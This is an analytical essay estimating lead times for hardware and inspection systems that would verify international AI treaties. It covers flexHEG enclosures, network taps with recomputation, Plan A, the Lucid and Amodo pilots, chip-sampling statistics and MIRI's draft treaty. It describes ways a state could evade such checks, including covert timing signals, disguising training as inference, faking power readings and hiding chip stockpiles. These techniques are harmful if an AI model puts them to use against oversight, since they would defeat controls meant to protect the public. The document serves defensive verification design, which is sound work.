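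Two of the projects are mainly software and mathematics, and they account for about half of the labour. AI systems have become much better at programming since April 2025, so this half should now go faster. Petrie and colleagues expected to use AI to write the checking software, and recommended that other AI systems use at least as much computing power to look for mistakes in it. There is less reason to expect a similar gain for the enclosure, because people still have to build it, install it and try to break it.

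If integration is difficult, the features have to wait for new AI chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change all the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older chips, which add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years. The first estimate is less certain. Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules, but Petrie and Aarne mention reports that a major change takes about three years. In that case, the total would be 5.7 to 6.9 years.

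The longer range is counted from when chipmakers begin active work. If they began in January 2027, older chips would stop mattering at the frontier between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

Neither range is an estimate of when the system could withstand a state attacker. Petrie and Aarne list red-team attacks on the combined system as follow-up work, to be done after integration. The two-to-four-year range is therefore for a device that might reach the inspected finish line if the red team found no serious flaw. The longer range includes time to manufacture and deploy a new design, but not to repair it after a successful attack.

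### Getting both sides to trust the device

Rival governments also have to accept the same hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that existing commercial designs would satisfy them for long, because chipmakers rush products to market and plan for weaker attackers. They point out that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an American enclosure had been weakened too.

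The countries could design the device together and require each side's engineers to justify every choice to the other. If they could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two disagreed. The blocs could also build separate enclosures and put one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the added cost from about 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which they think states would accept.

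Someone then has to check the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices thoroughly, including detailed imaging of the chip. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample included at least one would be 63%. For 5,000 devices it would be over 99%. Both figures are chances of detection only if testing a compromised device would reveal the flaw, which is doubtful for the best-hidden flaws. Aarne and Petrie believe states could expand a basic version of this oversight relatively quickly, but they don't say how many months or years it would take.

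### The 2027 goal

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies were planning huge data centres for 2025 to 2030, and might keep using them for AI development long afterwards. If flexHEGs arrived late, much of the important hardware would already be installed without them.

The goal was ambitious from the start. Two years from April 2025 is April 2027, so only the fastest case met the deadline, and it required a well-funded team to start immediately. New chips could not have replaced the old ones before the end of 2028.

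The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in grants recommended in late 2024, most of it from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The engineering company Amodo Design was to receive $1.2 million, two projects at the company Earendil $1.3 million between them, and TamperSec, which works on protection against physical tampering, $461,000. Most of the rest was for university groups. The total was less than half of the minimum budget that Petrie and Aarne later gave for their plan.

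By April 2025, a prototype could measure a chip's power use in detail. Power readings are difficult to fake without physically modifying the equipment, and they can help identify what kind of work a chip is doing. But a power meter is still far from an interlock that reads the chip's data inside a sealed enclosure. In *flexHEG*, a talk that February, Dalrymple (2025) divided the feasibility question into six smaller problems and said that not all were fully solved.

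*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an initial report that concerted research could produce compelling prototypes in about 18 months. An essay from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls for a three-year programme costing about $30 million. It would end with a mature prototype tested in realistic conditions, which industry would then develop into a product. This is slower than Petrie and Aarne's schedule, which has devices in data centres within two to four years. A programme starting in January 2027 would deliver its prototype around the end of 2029.

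Progress on the enclosure still looked limited in 2026. In March, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* noted that remote checks on chips would require better protection against tampering. In April, Ansari still rated tamper-resistant counters as immature. Large-scale deployment of a complete flexHEG in 2027 now looks very unlikely.

### MIRI's shorter lead times

MIRI was summarising *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI completed in November 2024. They estimated a lead time of one to three years for adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers. They estimated two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for those chips to make up the stock of chips in use.

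Scher and Thiergart assumed the attackers would be states with physical access to the chips and a willingness to spend billions of dollars on breaking the rules. Their estimates are shorter partly because they also assumed an extraordinary effort by the defenders, backed by political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but across the world. They called their assumptions very optimistic and had low confidence in most of the numbers.

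This explains much of the one-year difference for retrofits. Petrie and Aarne planned for an outside group that might get little help from chipmakers. In Scher and Thiergart's scenario, governments could order chipmakers to help and pay for several designs at once. Scher and Thiergart judged that flexHEGs need some innovation, but probably no more than 200 experts working for a year could provide. That much work would be more than twice the labour in the high version of Petrie and Aarne's plan.

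In the MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart allowed one or two years to develop their simplest device, a processor and enclosure that only verify a chip's location, and another year to mass-produce and install it. Petrie and Aarne's plan also calls for a detailed record of the chip's calculations and software to evaluate that record. The simpler device would be enough for a treaty that only required verifying where chips are, but a cap on training would require the fuller system Petrie and Aarne planned.

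The estimates for new chips differ for another reason. Scher and Thiergart write that new chips would take over a year to make up a large fraction of all computing power. Petrie and Aarne count the time until the old chips are no longer useful for frontier development, which they put at 2.7 to 3.9 years. Replacing those figures with one year lowers Petrie and Aarne's total from 3.7–7.9 years to 2–5 years, exactly the MIRI range. Scher and Thiergart may not have calculated it this way, but the match suggests that the two pairs disagree very little about engineering and differ mainly over how many old chips can remain when a state considers the work finished.

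### How fast old chips lose their share

Legacy chips are those made before a verification feature was introduced. Their share of the world's computing power falls as companies buy new chips, even if nobody discards the old ones. Suppose annual sales, measured in computing power, have long grown by a constant factor g. The total ever sold then also grows by a factor of g each year, while the legacy chips' computing power stays the same, so their share t years after the feature is introduced is 1/g^t.

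Petrie and Aarne relied on an older estimate from Epoch AI, that the installed computing power of Nvidia chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the world had 100 units of computing power when the new chips arrived, it would have 250 a year later, and the original 100 would make up 40%. Slower growth would make a large difference:

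| Growth in annual sales | Legacy share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold throughout | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 1.5-fold throughout | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2.5-fold until the new chips arrive, then 1.5-fold | 47% | 26% | 16% |

The last row shows the most realistic slowdown. Its shares are lower than with 1.5-fold growth throughout because sales would already be high when growth slowed, so each year's new chips would still be a large addition to the old stock.

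The same formula shows how strict Petrie and Aarne's standard is. With 2.3-fold growth, legacy chips would provide about 11% of total computing power after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. If growth dropped suddenly from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold, they would take about 3.8 to 6.1 years to fall to those shares, which would make the full estimate for new chips roughly five to ten years. Petrie and Aarne warn that growth might slow after 2030, when AI could be using a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

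A treaty might itself cause the slowdown. If states limited AI chip production, or if companies bought fewer chips because they could no longer train larger models, the old chips would keep a large share for longer. Owners might retire some, which would help, but inspectors would need to see those chips destroyed. Otherwise a state could report them as scrapped and move them to a secret site.

### Why the last few per cent matter

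Legacy chips remain usable even as their share of computing power falls. If a country had 2 million legacy chips, each as powerful as an H100, and its total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, those chips would provide only 6% of the total after three years, but all 2 million would still work. Hiding 1% of them would give the country 20,000 chips outside the system. Meta used 16,000 H100s for Llama 3 405B, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 less capable chips.

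Old chips normally stop mattering because developers keep training larger models, which need newer hardware. A treaty that capped training would stop that growth. A cluster that could train a model just above the cap in 2027 could still do so in 2032, and better training methods would probably let it produce a more capable model by then. The range of 2.7 to 3.9 years is therefore a reasonable guide to when old chips stop mattering while developers are racing, but it may be much too short under such a treaty.

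A hidden stock of 20,000 chips may be tolerable if the treaty is meant to prevent a training run that needs a million, but if it restricts who can use an existing dangerous model, a small cluster could be enough to violate it. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model from the protected system might require breaking into only one device.

They propose an international registry of legacy chips, with intelligence agencies watching for secret stockpiles. Inspectors could also retrofit the registered chips with a processor and enclosure, so the treaty would not have to wait for new chips to replace them. But inspectors can retrofit only the chips they can find. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to rely on states' own declarations, intelligence work and whistleblowers to find them, and consider retrofitting less reliable than adding the device to new chips at the factory.

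## Monitoring from outside the chip: the crash programme of one to two years

Some engineers would leave the chips alone and monitor the cables that carry data in and out of the data centre. Embedded off-switches and flexHEGs, by contrast, put hardware inside an AI chip or seal it in an enclosure, and rival governments then have to trust the result. The shortest recent estimate for a system meant to work against a state, one to two years, is for cable monitoring.

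### From a copied signal to a rerun

A developer who trains a secret model in a known data centre eventually has to get the model, or something it produces, out of the building. If inspectors can account for all the data that leaves, secret work there achieves little. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes a system based on this idea:

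1. Builders put a group of AI servers inside a physical boundary and route every data cable through a few monitored points. If the servers only run finished models, the group can be as small as a few hundred chips.
2. At each point, an optical splitter sends a copy of the traffic to a network tap. The tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes.
3. The prover stores the traffic itself and keeps a log of which job each part belongs to.
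4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must load the matching data into an audit facility, an isolated group of computers in the prover's own building.
5. The facility confirms that the data matches the hashes, reruns the job and compares the result with what left the servers. This is recomputation.
6. The facility tells the verifier whether the results matched, in a format that both sides agreed beforehand.

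The hashes stop the prover from rewriting its records after learning which jobs the verifier has picked, because the new records would produce different hashes.

Suppose a company declares that its servers spent the day answering customers' questions with an approved model. The verifier picks a hash from 2:05 p.m., and the company supplies the question and answer behind it. The audit facility reruns the question on the approved model and should get the same answer. If the company had sent out a piece of a secret model disguised as an answer, the rerun would produce a different answer.

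The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheat has to fool both today's checks and any invented while the records are kept.

### How many jobs to rerun

Inspectors can rerun a tiny share of the work and still catch most cheating. Suppose a data centre runs 10 million jobs a day and the state fakes one in every 1,000. If the audit facility reruns 3,000 jobs chosen at random, the chance that it picks only honest ones is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so the state has a 95% chance of being caught on the first day. A data centre ten times as large would need the same 3,000 reruns, because the chance of detection depends on the number of reruns and the share of jobs faked, not the total number of jobs.

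| Share of jobs faked | Chance of detection with 300 reruns | With 3,000 | With 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 63% |

A more cautious cheat could fake only one job in 10,000. With 3,000 reruns a day, its chance of being caught would be 26% on the first day and 95% within ten days. If each job is small, it would by then have used only 0.01% of the data centre's computing power for ten days, far too little for a large training run.

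These figures assume that an honest rerun always matches. AI chips round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on how many requests the chip is handling at once. If one honest rerun in 10,000 failed to match, 3,000 reruns a day at each data centre would cause a false alarm there about every three days. The prover can avoid most mismatches by recording how it grouped the requests and using software that fixes the order of the additions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that such software barely slows its systems, and another company, Thinking Machines, reports a 5% slowdown.

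### Why simple devices might be ready sooner

A flexHEG has to satisfy both governments. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The low-trust system avoids the problem by letting each side use its own devices and check the other's.

The tap belongs to the verifier but sits in the prover's data centre, so the prover will worry that it is a spying device. A second splitter therefore gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends out, and the prover recomputes the hashes to confirm that the message contains nothing else. The tap could still hide information in the exact timing of its signals or in small variations in the light. To remove anything hidden this way, the prover's equipment receives the signal and retransmits it. The verifier gets a copy of the new signal and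 checks that the hashes are unchanged.

The audit facility can use ordinary AI chips in a similar way. A small computer that the verifier trusts gives an AI chip the inputs to a job but withholds the prover's claimed answer. Without that answer, a compromised chip cannot fake a match. The prover can run its own version alongside the verifier's, and the two sides then compare results.

Both sides need to inspect only the splitters and similar optical parts, which contain no logic. If an inspector suspects one, a technician can replace it with a spare and send the suspect part to a laboratory.

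Taps are also a mature product. Stock exchanges use them to monitor trading networks, and telecoms companies use them for lawful interception. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. A tap is a box on a cable, so engineers can replace it if a red team finds a flaw, whereas fixing a flaw in an AI chip might have to wait for the next generation of chips.

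The argument from simplicity is weaker for the rest of the system. The audit facility has to run entire AI models, along with the software that judges them, which gives an attacker much more to attack. Even a tap needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn fast pulses of light into data, and it can take years to secure one well enough to satisfy one country's security agencies, let alone those of two countries.

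The system also depends on cameras, sensors or guards watching the equipment, because its designers doubt that anyone will soon make hardware that stays secure when a state has unsupervised access to it. It could therefore meet the standard for verification with inspections, but not the standard for verification without them.

### Oxford's design for the edge of the data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the tapping stage in detail. Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative published a version in April 2026, and a revised version followed in June. The design puts taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world, so that an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash.

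Hashes do not record exactly when each packet of data leaves, so a cheat could send a message by varying the timing without changing the contents. The device at the boundary therefore also cleans passing traffic of signals that a later rerun could not detect. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, calls it a "border patrol device". Cleaning the traffic makes the device more useful than a passive tap but also more complicated, because it handles live traffic and a fault could interrupt a customer's service.

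The Oxford design, described in the April version of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), is meant only to provide a reliable record for later checks. It leaves others to decide which uses of AI a treaty should allow and whether a declared job complies, and it does not cover undeclared computing power. Finishing the boundary device would therefore complete only one part of the verification system.

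The edge of the data centre is the easiest place to start because much less data crosses it than passes between chips inside a large training cluster. Cankaya thinks tapping the links between those chips would probably need a gradual build-up and random sampling. The first rule states could check this way is therefore likely to be that certain data centres only run finished models (inference). States would need longer before they could check a cap on the size of training runs, because the monitored boundary would have to enclose the whole training cluster or the taps would have to handle much faster links.

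### Plan A

The one-to-two-year estimate is associated with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The project is a small forecasting group best known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and its writers put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%.

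The time estimate comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which describes the monitoring in the plan's verification supplement as very-near-future technology that "would take 1-2 years to have ready". The essay's writer contributed some of the text of Plan A and had recently recommended grants to organisations building the technology, and so is well informed but hardly independent. The essay does not explain how the range was calculated or whether "ready" means that a red team has already attacked the system.

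The estimate covers only the technology, but the plan also makes strong political assumptions. It assumes that the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can visit. It also assumes that auditors in the chip factories confirm that new chips go to these data centres. These steps would also take time, although governments could do much of the work while engineers finished the monitoring equipment.

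In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1–1% more. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Taps at the edge would account for at most a tenth of the increase per data centre, even if that increase were only 0.1%, so most of the spending would be on other things.

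Kokotajlo's team believes that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that states could declare. Astral Codex Ten similarly says that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The plan tolerates the missing 1.5% because the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden programme would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with those chips. The plan relies heavily on that calculation, but the day after the release the project wrote that it still had "tons of uncertainty" about AI's future and the best strategies.

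In the interview, the president faces the choice in 2028 or 2029. If engineers started a full-scale programme in January 2027 and took one to two years, they would finish between January 2028 and January 2029. A programme that waited for the treaty would finish in 2029 at the earliest, and possibly not until 2031. This is a good reason to fund the work before anyone agrees to a treaty, even if the estimate is optimistic.

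### Objections to the plan's checks

Soon after the release, an outside reviewer published an assessment of Plan A's methods for restricting data centres to inference, and one of the plan's authors replied. The reviewer claimed no special expertise and took several figures from ChatGPT, so the numbers could be off by a factor of several. But the exchange shows which parts of the plan are engineering tasks and which still need research.

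The reviewer set a target of making training 1,000 times slower on monitored chips. The AI Futures Project's most optimistic figure for unmonitored computing power is one thousandth of the world's total. Beyond a 1,000-fold slowdown, a cheat would train faster on the unmonitored chips, so further restrictions on the monitored ones would achieve little.

**Limits on communication.** AI servers usually have a fast network for exchanging data during training and a second network for customers' requests and replies. Plan A would physically remove the fast network. The reviewer objected that the second network is perhaps only four times slower, so it would need a strict speed limit. At 10 megabytes a second for each rack of servers, sending a full update to a model with a trillion parameters would take more than a day. But researchers have developed ways to train with much less communication.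 Applying one published result to a model of that size suggests the limit would slow training about tenfold, although the method has worked only on a far smaller model and with few groups of machines.

The plan's author agreed that outgoing data was the main concern but said incoming data was also a problem. A small hidden cluster could train a model on data that the monitored chips produced, then send the improved model back to those chips. Limiting incoming data would make this harder, but it would also hinder legitimate services that process video.

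Regularly erasing everything the servers store would stop a secret training run from building up progress. When the reviewer asked why this was necessary if inspectors were already verifying everything that left the servers, the author answered that it was a second line of defence in case some information escaped unnoticed.

Wiping is also currently too slow. The engineering company Amodo Design has tested a method in which the verifier sends a short random seed and the servers use it to generate enough data to fill their memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. In the tests, Amodo allowed a millisecond for a reply, enough for the processor to compute about 41,000 hashes but not the 65,536 or more needed to recreate a missing entry.

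Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that erasing one unit of a modern Nvidia system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and around 24 hours with them. The firm's test disk slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed once its fast cache was full. Amodo had to correct its first published results, which left out part of a security requirement. The plan's author suggested keeping disks outside the racks, which would avoid the slowest step. Even 43 minutes is too long for some purposes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers wiping memory every few minutes, so that a developer could not finish uploading a new version of a model before losing it.

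Successful recomputation proves that a certain program produced a certain output, but that program could be a training program. The reviewer saw no general way to tell, particularly if someone had disguised the code or invented a new training method. The author replied that the verifier would not have to judge unfamiliar programs, because the two sides would agree on a list of permitted models and inference software, and the audit facility would check each job against it. This answers the objection for inference, but it moves some of the difficulty to the earlier stage of deciding what may go on the list.

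The reviewer also worried about secrecy, because the verifier's computers would process the prover's private data. Physical isolation might limit leaks to about 1 kilobit a second. At that speed, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take roughly 250 years, but stealing a 10-kilobyte description of a new training technique would take 80 seconds. The author agreed that this was an open problem. It is less serious under Plan A's default rules, which require developers to publish most of their research, than under a treaty that lets them keep it secret.

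If the prover supplied the computers for the reruns instead, the verifier could check only the size of each job's inputs and outputs and how much computing it needed. That may still be enough to rule out training. A request containing a million words or word fragments takes up about 2 megabytes, while repeating one training step of a very large model requires around 10 to 20 terabytes of data, millions of times more. The reviewer found this approach promising but had not yet worked out whether it solved the problem.

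A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was performed correctly without revealing the data, so no verifier's computer would need to handle the prover's secrets. Plan A treated such proofs as too computationally demanding, and in the reviewer's small-scale tests a proof took over a million times as long as the original calculation. But the prover would need to prove only a random sample of its outputs. With 0.1% of its computing power, it could prove one output in every billion. Plan A overlooked this option, as its author has acknowledged.

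The reviewer then found that a cheat could send tens of terabytes of data before being caught, not the few gigabytes originally estimated. The reviewer still considered this acceptable, which seems too generous, since a trillion-parameter model can fit into 1 terabyte. A larger sample would reduce the amount but require proportionally more resources. Some earlier proof systems have also had programming errors that let people prove false statements.

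The author's answers give engineers specific tasks: moving the disks, drawing up the list of models and taking larger samples. Communication limits cause a tenfold slowdown, well short of the target, so the plan depends on recomputation or proofs working at scale. Algorism, another critic, calls Plan A the best blueprint yet published but thinks its weakest part is human behaviour, not the technology.

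### The pilots

Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Language models choose each word partly at random, so two honest runs normally produce different text. The pilot therefore uses a method called DiFR, in which the prover and verifier share the same random seed, so that an honest rerun chooses nearly the same words despite small rounding differences. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (Amodo Design, 2026) also lists separate projects on hashing traffic, designing taps and measuring power use.

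Amodo has also graded the field's progress, in a status report on the engineering that Plan A's approach needs. *Fides*, an open-source software project that tries to fill some of the gaps, gives the report's totals as 17 areas of work, of which six have not started, seven are not on track, four are active and one is uncertain. Those four counts add up to 18, so one of the figures must be wrong, but either way most of the work was behind schedule or had not begun.

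The areas that matter most against a state are behind. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the basic algorithms have advanced significantly, but work is off track on the security of the recomputation servers, physical security, and checking that taps are correctly installed. Red-team attacks on recomputation have not started.

*Fides* also shows where AI could speed up the work. Its tested code addresses seven of the 11 areas in which software alone can help. In one simulation, a device hid a training step among ordinary inference jobs, and the checks caught it in the third of 15 rounds. But faster programming will do little for six other areas that are entirely physical, such as installing taps and shielding servers against hidden signals.

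Lucid, a startup, is setting up tests of the missing attacks. Its test site is inside a government-funded research institute that runs its own computing clusters, and the first version of the site covers two servers with eight H100s each. Lucid installs equipment to check where the chips are, how their owner is using them and which model they are running. The institute's red team then tries to defeat it with false power readings, forged reports from the chips, hidden network connections and physical tampering. Lucid does not see the test plan in advance, and the two sides agree before testing to publish the results even if they are bad.

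This arrangement is more valuable than a demonstration by the company that built the system, because that company has an incentive to choose tests it will pass. It will be especially useful to test the power readings. Lucid wants to estimate a chip's computing work from its power use to within 10%, but the reviewer of Plan A used an AI model to control the power use of a real training run so that a plot of it formed the outline of a reclining man. An attacker with that much control might also make training look like something else.

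Unlike the low-trust system, Lucid's first version relies partly on trusted execution environments in the processors and does not copy or store the full traffic. If it survives the red team, that will be good evidence for Lucid's combination of checks but only indirect evidence for taps and recomputation. Lucid also plans to develop recomputation prototypes that red teams can attack in its partners' clusters.

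### A demonstration and a device that a state would rely on

A working demonstration in one to two years looks realistic. Taps are already on sale, recomputation methods exist, and Amodo has H200s to try them on. Lucid expects to have a complete, red-teamed system within 18 months. If that period began in mid-2026, it will end around the start of 2028.

Lucid Computing says that the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack". The test site has 16 chips, while a large data centre may have 100,000 or more. Lucid says scaling up is unsolved, and thinks the hardest part is the number of devices on the cables and proving that each one is correctly installed. Even if every tap works perfectly, a state could hide traffic by sending it over an unmonitored cable.

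Governments would also want their own experts to attack the system. They would keep most of their findings secret, since neither side would want to tell the other which weaknesses it knew about. A public red team can show that a design is bad, but a design that passes its tests may still have weaknesses that a foreign intelligence agency could exploit.

A rough schedule might allow one year after Lucid's project for repairs and a second round of attacks, then another year to manufacture the equipment and install it in the largest data centres. It would finish in early 2030, a little over three years from now. Both allowances are guesses. A crash programme could save time by manufacturing taps during the tests, and a serious flaw in the audit facility could easily add a year. The schedule assumes that recomputation, which no red team has yet attacked, catches up with the rest by 2028.

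Political support is growing. Amodo Design reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The developers' cooperation would help because engineers need access to working clusters and only the developers can adapt their inference software so that reruns match.

Governments might also use an unfinished system if they only needed to slow a rival temporarily. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that a set of aggressive measures could probably cause a delay of at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. One measure would require developers to account for more than 95% of their computing power, leaving less than 5% for secret use. That would be a weak basis for a permanent treaty, but a year's delay could give engineers time to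 finish the stronger checks.

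## What existing tools and inspectors could do within a year

A treaty might not have to wait for hardware that can withstand attacks by a state. Governments could start with existing chips and data centres and send inspectors to make up for their weaknesses. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, who co-wrote the 2024 CNAS estimate, and Janet Egan of CNAS discuss this approach in *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, an August 2026 podcast interview from the Center for Humane Technology.

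### Twelve months with today's chips

Fist said governments in a hurry could "potentially get by" within 12 months by combining human inspections with security features that AI chips already have. The main features are encryption and confidential computing, which runs a job inside the chip's trusted execution environment. Fist called a system built on these features alone "extremely brittle", because anyone prepared to tamper with the chips could easily break it.

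The features leave a gap even if nobody tampers with them. According to Egan, owners can often prove something about a chip's work today, but they can also choose not to. A signed record that the chip ran an approved model at noon doesn't show what it did at one o'clock. To verify a ban on training, inspectors would have to account for all of the chip's time.

Telemetry could fill part of this gap. Signals such as power use and running time indicate how hard a chip is working without revealing its data. Egan said that early research can use these signals to distinguish training from inference. The Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks this may be trivial when the owner isn't disguising the work, but an open question when the owner is. A state breaking a treaty would have a strong reason to disguise its training, and the reviewer of Plan A has already shown how precisely an owner can shape a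 power reading.

New hardware would take longer. Fist said that chipmakers have to finalize a design about a year before production starts. It would then take at least another year for the new chips to provide most of the world's computing power. The total is at least two years from a finished design, and nobody has one yet.

Egan thought hardening verification devices against a sophisticated adversary was "well over a year" away, and gave no upper limit. A system introduced within 12 months would therefore use hardware that a state could defeat, and its reliability would depend mainly on inspectors.

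### How many chips to check

Fist said the world had about 20 million AI chips. He estimated that around 10,000 inspections a year could give inspectors 90% confidence that the chips were all in their expected places. He compared this with the roughly 3,000 inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out each year.

A sample of 10,000 chips cannot show that every chip is in place. If one chip were missing, the inspectors would have a 0.05% chance of picking it. A sample of that size makes sense only if they are looking for a diversion above a certain threshold, and Fist did not mention such a threshold in the interview.

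The missing number is probably in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper that Fist wrote with Erich Grunewald. If a fraction *f* of the chips on a register are missing, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing wrong is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this to 10% gives:

*n* = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *f*)

Fist and Grunewald wanted to detect the loss of 10,000 or more chips within any six-month period. With 20 million chips, the missing fraction *f* is 0.05% and the sample size *n* is about 4,600 every six months, or 9,200 checks a year. They rounded this to one check a year for every 2,000 chips, or 10,000 checks a year for 20 million chips, which is the figure in the interview.

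If governments were content to wait a full year for the result, the same 10,000 checks would have a 90% chance of revealing a loss of about 4,600 chips. Smaller diversions need more checks, roughly in proportion:

| Missing chips, out of 20 million | Random checks for a 90% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 460 |
| 10,000 | 4,600 |
| 4,600 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 46,000 |
| 100 | 460,000 |

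Inspectors could easily catch smuggling on the scale of recent years with random checks. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took around 140,000 chips to China in 2024, although the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total through 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's computing power. If 140,000 registered chips were missing from today's stock, checking about 330 at random would probably reveal a missing one. If a state took only 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for its V3 model, inspectors would need more than 22,000 checks.

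The formula works only with an accurate register. If 0.1% of the entries were wrong because of breakdowns, resales and typing errors, 10,000 checks would turn up about ten missing chips even if everyone was honest. A secret diversion of 4,600 chips would raise the expected number to about 12, too small a difference to notice. Inspectors would have to find out what had happened to each missing chip and keep up with ordinary failures. Fist and Grunewald estimated that about 5% of data-centre chips fail each year, which would now mean a million chips. A state could also report working chips as broken. The sample would not include chips that were never registered.

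The checks could be cheap. Fist and Grunewald suggested that owners post the selected chips to a US government office, where staff would need less than ten minutes to verify a chip's identity and look for tampering. At their prices, 10,000 checks a year would cost about $13 million, including $11 million for staff and equipment that the programme would need anyway.

Posting chips would work much less well under a treaty. The method relies on a deadline too short for a smuggler to get a chip back from China to Malaysia, but a state could keep its secret data centre an hour's drive from the declared one. Inspectors would need to arrive at the declared site and ask for a particular chip before anyone could fetch it. Remote location checks could reduce the number of visits, and Avellar suggests using them first and sending inspectors when a result looks odd.

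The comparison with the IAEA is only approximate, because the agency's inspectors visit whole sites. At one check for every 2,000 chips, a data centre with 100,000 chips would get 50 checks a year, and inspectors could do several in one visit. But current inspection capacity is very small. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* reports that the US export-control agency makes about 1,500 checks a year on how foreign buyers use all kinds of controlled goods. The US agency has one officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

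### MIRI's draft treaty

Checking that chips are in the right place does not show what they are computing. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would therefore gather the chips into monitored sites and give inspectors continuing access. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they believe this would be "technically sufficient" to hold off superintelligence if states did it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective.

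Under the draft, states would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is above the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers, the same amount of hardware as in Lucid's test site, and cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed in a low-precision format, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They could reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years. A hidden cluster of the permitted size would therefore be little use for a prohibited run.

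This protection weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, the 16 chips could reach in about 80 days a level of ability that had taken two years. The draft therefore also bans research that would enable such progress, and governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to verify the ban. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

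Random checks could not enforce a limit as low as 16 chips. Finding 16 missing chips among 20 million with 90% confidence would take about 2.7 million checks. Inspectors would need something closer to a complete count wherever anyone had more than two servers' worth of chips, including at some universities and medium-sized companies. Most of the computing power would be easier to reach because, according to Fist, large American cloud companies use about 70% of the world's AI chips.

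Scher and colleagues want chips to have tamper-resistant mechanisms eventually, but their treaty could take effect before those mechanisms exist. Inspectors would have physical access from the start, and better hardware would later allow fewer inspections and a wider range of permitted uses. If this is right, states could sign a treaty before the engineering was finished, and the remaining years of work would make it less intrusive.

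Their confidence depends on finding the chips. They care about the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so new production would not remove the need to find the old ones. They also reject a voluntary declaration, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

### If a state refuses inspectors or hides its chips

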